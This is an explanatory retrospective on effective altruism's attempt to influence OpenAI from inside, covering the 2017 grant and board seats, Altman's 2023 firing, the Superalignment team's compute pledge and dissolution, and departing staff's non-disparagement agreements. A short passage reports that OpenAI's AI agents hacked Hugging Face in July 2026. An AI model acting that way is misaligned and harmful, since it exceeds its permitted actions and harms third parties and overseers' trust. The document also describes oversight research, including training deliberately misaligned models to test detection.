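# Did effective altruism's strategy of influencing OpenAI from inside fail? The 2024 retrospectives

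## What the inside strategy was, and why it was questioned in 2024

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Some of its members give to global health charities or campaign against factory farming. Others work on risks from advanced AI, because they fear that systems much more capable than people could escape human control or give a few people the means to do enormous damage. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with roots in the movement, counts reducing the chance of an AI catastrophe among the world's most pressing problems.

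From 2017, people and institutions in effective altruism (EA) tried to make OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, safer by funding it, sitting on its board and working there. Forum writers often call this inside strategy the "inside game". In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, and the team's two leaders left. Writers on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a related forum about reasoning and AI risk, then argued over whether the strategy had failed.

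OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as its first two directors. Its mission was to build safe AI and spread the benefits widely, though in its early years most of its work went into making AI more powerful. That research became expensive, and in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company that could take money from investors. Their returns were capped, and the nonprofit's board kept control of the company. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, replying to Wei Dai on the EA Forum in November 2023, pointed out that this control was unusual, because other nonprofits that own companies, such as Mozilla, simply hold the shares. Altman took no equity and gave the board the power to fire him, so on paper a few board members had the final say over the whole enterprise.

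### The reasoning

Open Philanthropy (2017) made the fullest early case for the strategy when it explained why it was giving OpenAI $30 million. The grantmaker, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It expected that a small number of companies would probably build "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It looked for organisations outside universities and government that were openly working towards this, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It found two, OpenAI and DeepMind, and thought a third, Vicarious, might qualify. It thought OpenAI would quite likely have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. That forecast has held up well. In 2024, 80,000 Hours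 still put OpenAI among the four leading companies, with Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic.

If a few companies matter that much, it helps to be close to them early. Open Philanthropy distrusted plans that reached more than ten years ahead, and it preferred being in a position to react to events over betting on any one line of research. It also expected to disagree with OpenAI on some things. OpenAI had launched with an emphasis on distributing AI broadly, which Open Philanthropy suspected could backfire if some breakthroughs needed to stay secret.

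A company can also change the people who join it to influence it. In March 2024, forum user Siebe asked what the movement should change, given how Altman had behaved (*What should the EA/AI safety community change*). One commenter, Jason, compared the situation to a teenager who falls in with a bad crowd and usually changes more than the crowd does. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted similarly worried that new employees at frontier companies would come to take the risks less seriously because of the people around them, without having heard any good argument.

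Safety research was a more practical reason to be inside. In the early 2010s, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, people who wanted to study alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) found more money, time and prestige at places like DeepMind than at universities. The gap widened as models grew. Employees can experiment on stronger models with more computing power, and can talk to the people who will have to carry out a safety policy. But safety research can also speed up AI. The standard example, which 80,000 Hours discusses, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Alignment researchers see it as a way to control models, but it also made models far more useful, which arguably drew more effort into the race. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still lowers risk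 on balance, but says it is very controversial which research does.

The last argument for the inside strategy was legitimacy. In 2017 few machine-learning researchers wanted to build a career on AI risk, and Open Philanthropy hoped that safety work inside a leading lab would make the subject respectable and create jobs in it. But the association could also make the lab look respectable. Critics later accused OpenAI of safety-washing, or using safety work and safety-minded associates to look more responsible than it was.

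A bolder version of the argument is that the whole company can be a force for good, because a responsible company at the front of the field can set standards that its rivals copy. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules for handling more dangerous models, which OpenAI and DeepMind seem to have imitated within a year. On this view, even an employee with no safety duties does good by helping the right company stay ahead. Almost everything depends on judging the company's leaders correctly, since an employee who misjudges them may spend years helping a dangerous company move faster.

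People in EA acted on this reasoning through three means of influence:

- **Money and board seats.** Open Philanthropy's grant came with a place on OpenAI's board, and so with a share of formal power over the chief executive.
- **Safety staff.** Researchers worried about AI risk took jobs at OpenAI, where they had their own work and their powers of persuasion, but no vote.
- **Career advice.** 80,000 Hours wrote about such jobs and advertised them, which affected the choices of people it might never meet.

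### From the grant to the resignations

The main events run as follows.

- **March 2017.** Open Philanthropy announces the $30 million grant, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joins OpenAI's board.
- **2019.** OpenAI sets up the for-profit company under the nonprofit's control.
- **2021.** Karnofsky leaves the board because his wife, Daniela Amodei, has helped to found Anthropic, a rival company. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joins it. Users in an EA Forum thread, *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI?*, notice the change from the list of directors on OpenAI's website.
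- **July 2023.** OpenAI announces the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike.
- **November 2023.** The board fires Altman on the 17th. He is back within days, and Toner and most of the others who voted against him lose their seats.
- **14 May 2024.** Sutskever and Leike resign, a day after OpenAI unveils its new model GPT-4o.
- **17 May 2024.** Leike publicly criticises OpenAI's priorities. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI has dissolved the team and will fold its work into wider research, as Fortune (2024) relates. Sutskever, by contrast, had left with a message that he was "confident" OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

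"EA" is a loose label for some of these people. Gwern applied it to the directors who removed Altman, but only for the sake of argument, and said he did not really agree with the label. Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI, and nobody in the movement had placed him there.

### Who wrote the retrospectives

The retrospectives came in two bursts, after the board crisis and after the resignations. They are mostly forum posts with long comment threads, and some of the best arguments are in the comments. The writers often admitted how little they knew. *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong "quick take" (a short informal post), attacked the 2017 grant, though Fowler said at the top that he had no knowledge of Open Philanthropy's internal workings. In *A Tale of Two Sams* (2024), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller compared Altman to Sam Bankman-Fried, the EA donor whose cryptocurrency exchange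 FTX had collapsed in fraud. He added that he had written "hastily, bluntly, with emotion". A third dispute, *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, concerned career advice.

Outsiders had little information to go on. In the LessWrong thread *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024), commenters counted 180 days since Altman's firing and debated whether Sutskever had been serving six months' notice. Others thought OpenAI had timed the news so that GPT-4o would overshadow it, but nobody in the exchange could confirm either explanation.

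The people who could have settled these questions mostly kept quiet. Dai complained in 2023 that the insiders best placed to draw lessons were "choosing or committed to not talking". Part of the reason emerged in May 2024, when it became public that OpenAI had used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company. 80,000 Hours notes that the terms forbade them even to mention the agreements. A former employee's silence is therefore weak evidence that all was well. Confidentiality also makes the inside strategy harder to defend, because a director who talked Altman out of something in a board meeting usually cannot say so.

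### Three separate questions

People debating the inside strategy often conflate three questions: whether it was a bad bet given what people could know when they made the decision (*ex ante*), whether it turned out badly (*ex post*), and whether anyone should continue it.

All three depend on the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened if Open Philanthropy had not made the grant, or if a particular person had not taken the seat or the job. If a researcher turns down a post at OpenAI and an equally good candidate takes it, the refusal changes very little, and accepting would have changed little too. 80,000 Hours doubts that this is what usually happens. Companies tend to pick the person they expect to do the job best, and skilled people are scarce, so one more recruit probably means that more work gets done. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the researcher had chosen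 differently, so two informed people can disagree about whether the same career helped.

A bet can be good and still lose. Open Philanthropy explained this with a simple example in a 2016 post on "hits-based giving", its policy of backing long shots. One grant of $1 million will certainly prevent 500 early deaths. Another grant of the same size has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The expected value, the average result over many such bets, is the same:

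$$0.10 \times 5{,}000 + 0.90 \times 0 = 500.$$

Open Philanthropy described its OpenAI grant as a "relatively small chance of very large impact". A funder who makes grants like this can fail nine times out of ten without having made a mistake.

A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a decision was bad, and critics of the strategy need better evidence than the fact that it failed. For example, an observer might think a grant was equally likely to have had a 10% or a 1% chance of success. If the grant fails, which was 90% likely in the first case and 99% likely in the second, the observer should raise the probability that it was the worse bet only from 50% to about 52%.

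They can, however, dispute the assumption that a failure has zero value. Money, talent and a good reputation might have helped OpenAI build dangerous systems sooner, in which case a failed attempt to influence it would have done harm. If each failure in the example caused 100 deaths, the expected value of the long shot would drop from 500 to 410, and above about 555 deaths per failure it would do more harm than good on average. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* (2025), which updates the 2016 post, concedes that failed high-risk bets "can have real costs" and that the funder's estimates are probably too optimistic. The possible harm is the strongest ground for an ex ante objection, because people could have considered it in 2017.

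The replies to Fowler's quick take show how easily people confuse whether the grant was a bad decision at the time with whether it turned out badly. Fowler argued that the grant had obviously been bad from the start, partly citing the board's failure to remove Altman. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that when the board fired Altman, prediction markets gave a good chance that he would not return. Had he stayed out, Fowler would hardly have called the grant's effect on governance "underwhelming". Fowler partly conceded the point, but he pointed out that Open Philanthropy knew OpenAI much better than the average bettor did. Another commenter proposed a fairer way to judge whether failure was the default outcome, which was to check whether anyone had said so at the time.

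In a comment on Siebe's question, Ben West cited a 2017 post whose author had talked to many people in the AI risk community and found none who would defend the original idea of OpenAI as their own opinion. West thought the people who got involved knew that their priorities differed from OpenAI's and still considered it worth working there, and he did not conclude that they had been foolish. Jason agreed that the warnings were familiar and wondered how much weight anyone had given them. The post West found rules out the excuse that nobody could have seen the trouble coming.

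Whether to continue the strategy depends on present conditions, so judging the 2017 grant doesn't settle it. Someone who thinks the grant was a sensible bet can still tell a young researcher to stay away from OpenAI, which by 2024 was much richer and had nobody like Karnofsky or Toner on its board. A critic of the grant might still want every safety researcher to stay, because OpenAI will go on building powerful AI with or without them. Miller wanted people in EA to stop treating AI companies as allies and to stigmatise the whole industry. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that every strategy, including politics, means dealing with ruthless people, and that it was too early to commit the whole movement to one strategy.

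80,000 Hours moved part of the way towards the critics. Its 2023 summary in *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance among the advantages of working at one. By August 2024, it told readers that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there, though it still thought some safety roles were among the best available. The disagreement continues. In October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio urged the researchers he had trained, and those who had trained on his work, to leave.

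## The $30 million grant and the board seats

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal of $10 million a year for three years in general support, along with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research, close study of future policy problems, and good basic research.

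Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". So the grant has to be judged mainly by what Karnofsky and his successor could do on the board, and most of that happened in private.

The two organisations were already close. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers when it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading labs. These ties probably gave it good information about OpenAI's research. They may also have made it easier to trust OpenAI's leaders, whom it described as "highly value-aligned with us".

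Open Philanthropy said in advance how it would judge the result. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading AI groups, and how far the two organisations agreed about the risks. It planned an informal review every year and a more thorough one after three years, before any renewal.

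Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the thorough review. An EA Forum user who searched for it could not find it, and also found no later grants to OpenAI in Open Philanthropy's database. The user guessed that Open Philanthropy had stopped seeing OpenAI as a force for good. Another user thought the reason was that OpenAI could raise money from investors after 2019, so another grant would have achieved much less.

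OpenAI clearly remained one of the leading groups. The other two questions depend on what happened on the board.

### What the directors could and couldn't do

Little is known about Karnofsky's four years as a director. An anonymous EA Forum commenter who had "debriefed with Holden" wrote that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. The commenter was unsure what else they could legally share, and did not identify any decision that OpenAI would have made differently without Karnofsky.

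When Karnofsky left the board in 2021, Helen Toner joined, so it still had a member who had worked at Open Philanthropy. But she did not represent Open Philanthropy, which had never described any right to name a successor. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been a director since 2018. In testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said she had joined "cautiously optimistic" about a structure designed to resist pressure from investors. But that structure could work only if OpenAI's managers kept the board informed.

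Toner said in December 2023 that the board had fired Altman over a lack of trust, not over AI safety (Fortune, 2023). In her first long account, an interview in May 2024, she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty (Hetzner, 2024). Much of the detail came out two years later, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Toner testified that directors were routinely not told about major developments and learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them.

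Toner and McCauley had lost a fight with Altman, so their word alone might not persuade a sceptic. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that Shivon Zilis, another former director, also testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about how OpenAI released ChatGPT. But Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. The testimony of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, is harder to dismiss. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her saying that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Murati said she did not think he had been telling the truth.

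Altman denied being dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict didn't settle whether Altman misled his directors. Either way, the two organisations were no longer "highly value-aligned" in any useful sense by November 2023, when a director with ties to Open Philanthropy voted to fire Altman because she did not believe him.

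The firing failed partly because of how the directors went about it. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, gives the fullest account of the preparations. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would make the board's discussions "disappear". Most or all of his screenshots came from Murati, and he did not check several of the stories with the people involved. One concerned the safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model, apparently the episode Murati later described under oath. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

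A more careful board might still have lost. Large numbers of employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman stayed away. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. He disagreed, and he signed the letter asking for Altman's return because he wanted to save the company. The directors had the legal power to fire Altman but could not make the staff or Microsoft accept a new chief executive. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

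The personal ties that Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 also hurt it later. In October 2023, Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, and he at one point told Altman that he supported removing her from the board. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer went through Toner's connection to Open Philanthropy and its connection to Karnofsky, whose wife and brother-in-law were at Anthropic. OpenAI could easily use these ties to make an independent director look partisan, though none of this shows that Toner acted for a competitor.

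### The argument over blame

In a quick take in May 2024, Fowler argued that OpenAI was putting more powerful AI ahead of safety, and that this was the default outcome because people and companies rarely turn down huge profits and power. He also argued that decision-makers who suffer no consequences for terrible decisions have no "skin in the game". He concluded that everyone involved in recommending the grant, including Karnofsky and Christiano, "shouldn't be allowed anywhere near AI Safety decision making in the future".

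In the replies, he listed the ways he thought the grant had done harm. In his view, it had done little for governance, had helped OpenAI safety-wash its products and had led people to take jobs there. It had also directly funded an organisation that was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in all areas. He added that Open Philanthropy had been too open to sharing such technology freely, but he withdrew that criticism after another commenter quoted the relevant paragraph to him.

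Shlegeris accepted that a sufficiently obvious blunder would be a reason to distrust the people who made it, but he did not think Fowler had come close to showing one. Open Philanthropy had paid for influence, not for faster AI, and prediction markets had given Altman's removal a real chance of lasting. But on 18 November 2023, the day after the firing, one EA Forum user wrote that the original grant still looked like a good bet, but worried that Altman would return and remove the safety-focused directors, which is roughly what happened.

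Another commenter on Fowler's post thought that $30 million for a board seat at the future leader of the field still looked reasonable, and that the real mistake was losing the seats. At the start of 2023 about half the board seemed to care about AI safety, and a year later none of it did. The commenter was surprised that nobody had fought harder to keep the seats. The complaint is fair, but it also counts against the original decision, because Open Philanthropy had tied its influence to one man who was about to marry into the family of an OpenAI researcher. Some conflict of interest was easy to imagine in 2017, even though nobody could have known that the Amodeis would found a competitor.

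Several people objected to the call for punishment. One thought it sounded like scapegoating and quoted Google's engineering handbook, which recommends "blameless" reviews because people hide their mistakes when they expect to be punished. Critics replied that such reviews work inside a company, where a manager can order an investigation, but that nobody could order an investigation of Karnofsky. By the end of the exchange, the person who had quoted the handbook was suggesting a public apology instead.

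Commenters had a similar dispute about incentives. If funders lose their positions whenever a bold grant fails, they will learn to make safe ones, and nobody will notice the good opportunities they passed up. Another commenter proposed the more sensible test of how leaders treated people who disagreed with them. Someone who admits a decision is a close call and turns out to be wrong deserves more patience than someone who used their influence to dismiss critics.

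The sharpest disagreement was about the inside strategy as a whole. One commenter offered to argue that it had been "really bad, failed in predictable ways" and had badly damaged trust in the community's leaders. Another offered to argue the opposite, since even now "having tried to play the inside game at labs looks pretty good", though some particular efforts had used up resources that could have done more elsewhere. Asked whether anyone had predicted the failure, the first commenter claimed to have argued publicly since 2018 that incentives and conflicts of interest would make the strategy fail. They did not link to the old comments, but said that people in leadership at the labs would confirm it. If they did make that prediction, it was a good one, since Karnofsky lost his seat because of a conflict of interest and financial incentives helped to bring Altman back.

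### What would have happened without the grant

Fowler's most serious charge was that the money sped up dangerous AI. He cited OpenAI's spending of $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, which was a quarter of its expenses. Its total spending was therefore about $32 million, and Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year equaled nearly a third of that. The whole grant would have covered about eleven months of spending at the 2017 rate.

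The commenter who had debriefed with Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without Open Philanthropy at "effectively 0%". They thought it more likely that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019, or that its other funders would have given more. If the first guess is right, the grant kept OpenAI a pure nonprofit for a little longer. The same commenter remembered Altman as relaxed about the board seat, offering it as a friendly invitation rather than selling it reluctantly, so perhaps Open Philanthropy could have had it for a smaller grant.

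A sceptic replied that research is partly luck, and that money buys more attempts. Imagine that OpenAI draws balls from an urn at $1 million each, and that each has a 1% chance of being a breakthrough impressive enough to attract a big investor. If OpenAI already has $m$ million to spend, another $30 million raises its chance of at least one breakthrough by

$$0.99^{m}\,(1-0.99^{30}) \approx 0.26 \times 0.99^{m}.$$

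If OpenAI has no other money, the grant adds 26 percentage points. If it already has $100 million, the grant adds about 9.5, and if it has $1 billion, almost nothing. So the argument depends on how much OpenAI could have raised elsewhere. Its original backers, including Musk, had pledged up to $1 billion, though it is unclear how much they would have paid. The first commenter, who had sat on the board of the AI company Vicarious, rejected the urn model. In their experience, investors would fund a company with a good story and modest milestones, so OpenAI did not need a spectacular result to survive.

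Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the strongest defence of the grant in 2023, before the board crisis. He thought it was quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had ever made, because it had bought influence cheaply and pushed OpenAI to take alignment more seriously. When another user objected that even a tiny contribution to the AI race could outweigh these benefits, the discussion turned to a hypothetical trade in which the grant made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. That trade would do more good than harm unless a 1% speed-up does more than 5,000 times as much harm as a 1% increase in focus does good.

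The numbers were only illustrative, and the thread included a warning that the real speed-up was probably far greater than 0.001%. At 0.1%, the ratio falls from 5,000 to 50. The user who raised the objection guessed that the harm from a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh the benefit of a 5% gain in focus, but was so unsure that a decent counterargument could have changed their mind. Nobody had measured the 5% either. Another argument in the grant's defence was that the $30 million had much less effect than the people with EA motives who worked at OpenAI, most of whom would have been there without the grant.

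What looks like a transcription error makes Karnofsky's own verdict on the grant less clear. In Patel's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, an interview from 2023, he appears to deny that it was "one of the better grants we've made", and then adds "not one of the worse ones". The sentence makes little sense unless the denial is a mistake. Some forum readers took it as a sign of deep uncertainty, but the rest of his answer is favourable. He did not accept that the grant had been net negative, and he thought OpenAI was probably more concerned about AI risk than whatever company would have replaced it. He also said that taking part in its early decisions had brought benefits. Karnofsky was hardly a neutral judge, and he was speaking before the board crisis.

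On the evidence so far, the money probably changed less than Fowler feared. The influence is harder to assess. Open Philanthropy's own test was whether there were concrete differences in what OpenAI did, and its defenders have not been able to name many in public. The clearest result of the board seats was a five-day attempt to replace Altman, which left fewer safety-minded people on the board.

### Leverage from outside

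After the crisis, one EA Forum post argued that safety advocates had spent nearly a decade currying favor with OpenAI and should now use political pressure as well. A commenter warned against taking on Altman, who had just outmaneuvered two senior members of the movement. Another replied that Altman had done this inside OpenAI, where staff had careers at stake and Microsoft had profits at stake, and that politicians had different incentives.

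The events of 2025 gave that reply some support. In December 2024 OpenAI had proposed a restructuring that would have turned its nonprofit into a minority shareholder that mainly made grants. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, rejected it. Under their deal with OpenAI, the nonprofit keeps the right to appoint and fire the for-profit's directors, and its mission comes before profit on questions of safety and security. A four-person Safety and Security Committee can block a model's release. The attorneys general meet senior staff four times a year and can sue if OpenAI breaks the agreement.

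This is more than Open Philanthropy ever had. Officials who enforce charity law do not need Altman's goodwill, and his employees cannot get rid of them by threatening to resign. But they could intervene only because OpenAI's founders had chosen to set it up as a charity.

The agreement has weak points too. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the original plan, thought the result much better than that plan but a catastrophe compared with what OpenAI promised in 2015. The nonprofit gave up its exclusive control over AGI, and Microsoft may now sell products based on AGI until 2032. When the deal was made, the safety committee had four part-time volunteers and no permanent staff. One of the volunteers was D'Angelo, who had helped fire Altman in 2023 and kept his seat. Whitmer doubted the committee's members would have the nerve to block a product worth billions.

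The committee faced a public test in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the committee was overseeing its review of the breach, according to Fortune (2026). The company also called in outside researchers, including people from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving had helped to start Redwood and had given it $36 million in November 2025. Coefficient Giving, which had once given OpenAI $30 million, was now funding people who could investigate the company.

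Redwood had far less formal power than a director. It was involved only because OpenAI chose to invite it, and it had no vote on what the company did next. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, who by then worked at Redwood, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could publish an account of what the agents had done, but OpenAI could redact it. They said that, apart from the cases they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

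Karnofsky's seat had also begun with OpenAI's consent, but the two investments differ in what the funder has left if the relationship breaks down. Open Philanthropy lost its influence over OpenAI when the directors it trusted lost their seats. If OpenAI stops inviting Redwood, the researchers can still study other companies' models or work for a regulator that does not need an invitation.

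## The safety staff and the end of the Superalignment team

Safety researchers at OpenAI had no vote on its board, but they worked with its models every day and could argue with the people who built them. In July 2023 OpenAI gave them its most ambitious safety project. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike wrote that AI much smarter than people could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. Existing alignment methods depend on people judging what a model does, and people can't reliably judge a model much smarter than they are. Sutskever and Leike wanted their new team to solve the core technical problems in four years.

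The Superalignment team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on a huge scale. To get there, the team would use AI to help people check other AI, and would study how a model trained on tasks that people can supervise behaves on tasks they can't. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

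One EA Forum commenter called all this window dressing, arguing that because the plan needed more capable AI, OpenAI could now present its race to build it as safety work. Another worried that researchers elsewhere would assume OpenAI was handling the problem. Others were pleased, and one called the plan a "tremendous step up" from the state of the field.

This was not an effective altruist team, and EA can claim little credit for creating it. Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI, and Leike already ran its alignment work. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) describes both as top researchers who were seriously concerned about AI risk, and does not connect them with the movement. Most of OpenAI's previous alignment group joined the team, along with researchers from other parts of the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a younger member, did have a direct connection to EA, because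 he had worked for the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's EA grantmaker. But the inside strategy relied on people with these concerns gaining influence, and here they had senior jobs, a public mandate and a promise of resources.

### The 20% pledge

OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" to the problem over four years. Compute is the computing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and it is usually AI researchers' scarcest resource. Leike said "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

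The pledge was smaller than it sounded. One LessWrong reader was fairly sure it meant a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would have for four years. Taken literally, it covered only a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and a fixed amount becomes a smaller share as the total grows. A forum commenter noted that training compute was growing about 4.2 times a year. If OpenAI's stock of compute had grown at the same rate, 20% of the 2023 stock would have equalled

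$$\frac{20\%}{4.2} \approx 4.8\%$$

of the stock a year later, and after four years

$$\frac{20\%}{4.2^{4}} \approx 0.06\%.$$

These figures are only an illustration, because the growth rate is for training runs, not OpenAI's own holdings. But they explain why some people on LessWrong never understood the excitement about the pledge.

Even so, all six people familiar with the team's work who were interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said it never received anything close to 20% of OpenAI's July 2023 stock of compute. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings. The sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Murati had also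 supplied most of the evidence for Sutskever's memo against Altman, so blaming the refusals on Altman alone would be too simple.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on when the compute was due and whom it was for. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI had not broken the promise when it dissolved the team after ten months. In a letter to US senators that summer, the company said that the pledge had always covered safety work across OpenAI rather than one team. The launch announcement gives this some support, since it promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected "many teams to contribute". But it also introduced the new team and the compute in the same sentence and called the team OpenAI's "chief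 basic research bet". Refusing the team's requests while the team was far below 20% is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the promise.

The dispute matters to anyone who takes a safety job at an AI company. Leike was an executive backed by a public commitment, and he still had to ask for chips every quarter. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments over chips, but he never returned to work after the November 2023 board crisis.

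### Two ways of leaving

Leike announced his resignation in two words and explained it three days later in a series of posts, which *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* quotes at length. He had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to do this research. He had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", and they had finally reached a breaking point. He thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and the effects of AI on society. He was worried that the company was not on course to get these right.

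He then turned to his own team, which he said had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute for crucial research. His best-known charge was that over the past years safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike had given up on his own position, but he did not tell anyone else to leave. He ended by telling OpenAI's employees that he believed they could change its culture and that he was counting on them, which Goldman and Kahn (2024) also report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

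Sutskever's message was much warmer. He called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that it would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman, Murati, its president Greg Brockman and the new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Six months earlier he had voted to fire Altman. EA Forum users wondered whether he was sincere or just polite, and one noted that "confident" could still leave a 5% chance that AI kills everyone. Leike was in a better position to judge how the team was doing because, according to Kahn's sources, Sutskever had not directed it or had access to its work since Thanksgiving.

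Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". He and Brockman then published a longer statement. They cited the work that had gone into releasing GPT-4 safely and said they might delay future releases to meet their safety bar, but didn't mention compute. Kahn read the statement as shifting emphasis towards testing the models OpenAI was building and away from theoretical work on how to control much stronger ones.

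Salib argued that the resignations were themselves alarming. OpenAI had the best models to study and enormous resources, so people who took AI risk seriously would give up jobs there only if the company had abandoned its support for safety work. He considered whether alignment research had simply become obsolete, but in that case Leike and Sutskever could easily have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable. This is a good argument about Leike, who gave the same reason himself, but it is weaker for Sutskever, who had lost a power struggle and soon started his own company. Two of the seven or so safety researchers who left in the six months after the board crisis, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, did not resign at all. OpenAI fired them for allegedly leaking information.

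### Who remains, and who can speak

Critics of the inside strategy often describe what followed as evaporative cooling. When water evaporates, the fastest molecules escape first, which cools the rest. If the people most worried about AI risk leave a company first, those who remain are less worried on average. Suppose ten employees have concern levels of 1 through 10. If the two most worried resign, the average falls from 5.5 to 4.5, although nobody has changed their mind. The next most worried person then has fewer allies and more reason to leave.

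OpenAI's alignment staff kept shrinking. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over Leike's responsibilities in May and left for Anthropic in August. Fortune (2024) named seven other researchers who had left by then, including Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI's governance team that spring, said the resignations had decimated the staff working on AGI safety.

Growth also diluted OpenAI's safety staff. The company had about 770 employees at the time of the board crisis and about 1,700 a year later. The Superalignment team had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it. Even if all of them had stayed, their share of the staff would have fallen from about 3% to 1.5%.

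Those who left often weren't free to explain why. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, the company had used lifelong non-disparagement agreements since at least 2017. The agreements were tied to employees' pay, much of which came as units that entitled them to a share of OpenAI's profits. New employees agreed in writing that when they left, they would sign a "general release", usually a promise not to sue, within 60 days or lose all their units, including those they had already earned. The document they received on leaving also contained the lifelong ban on criticism. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the document, called it "extremely restrictive" in a passage quoted by Willison (2024).

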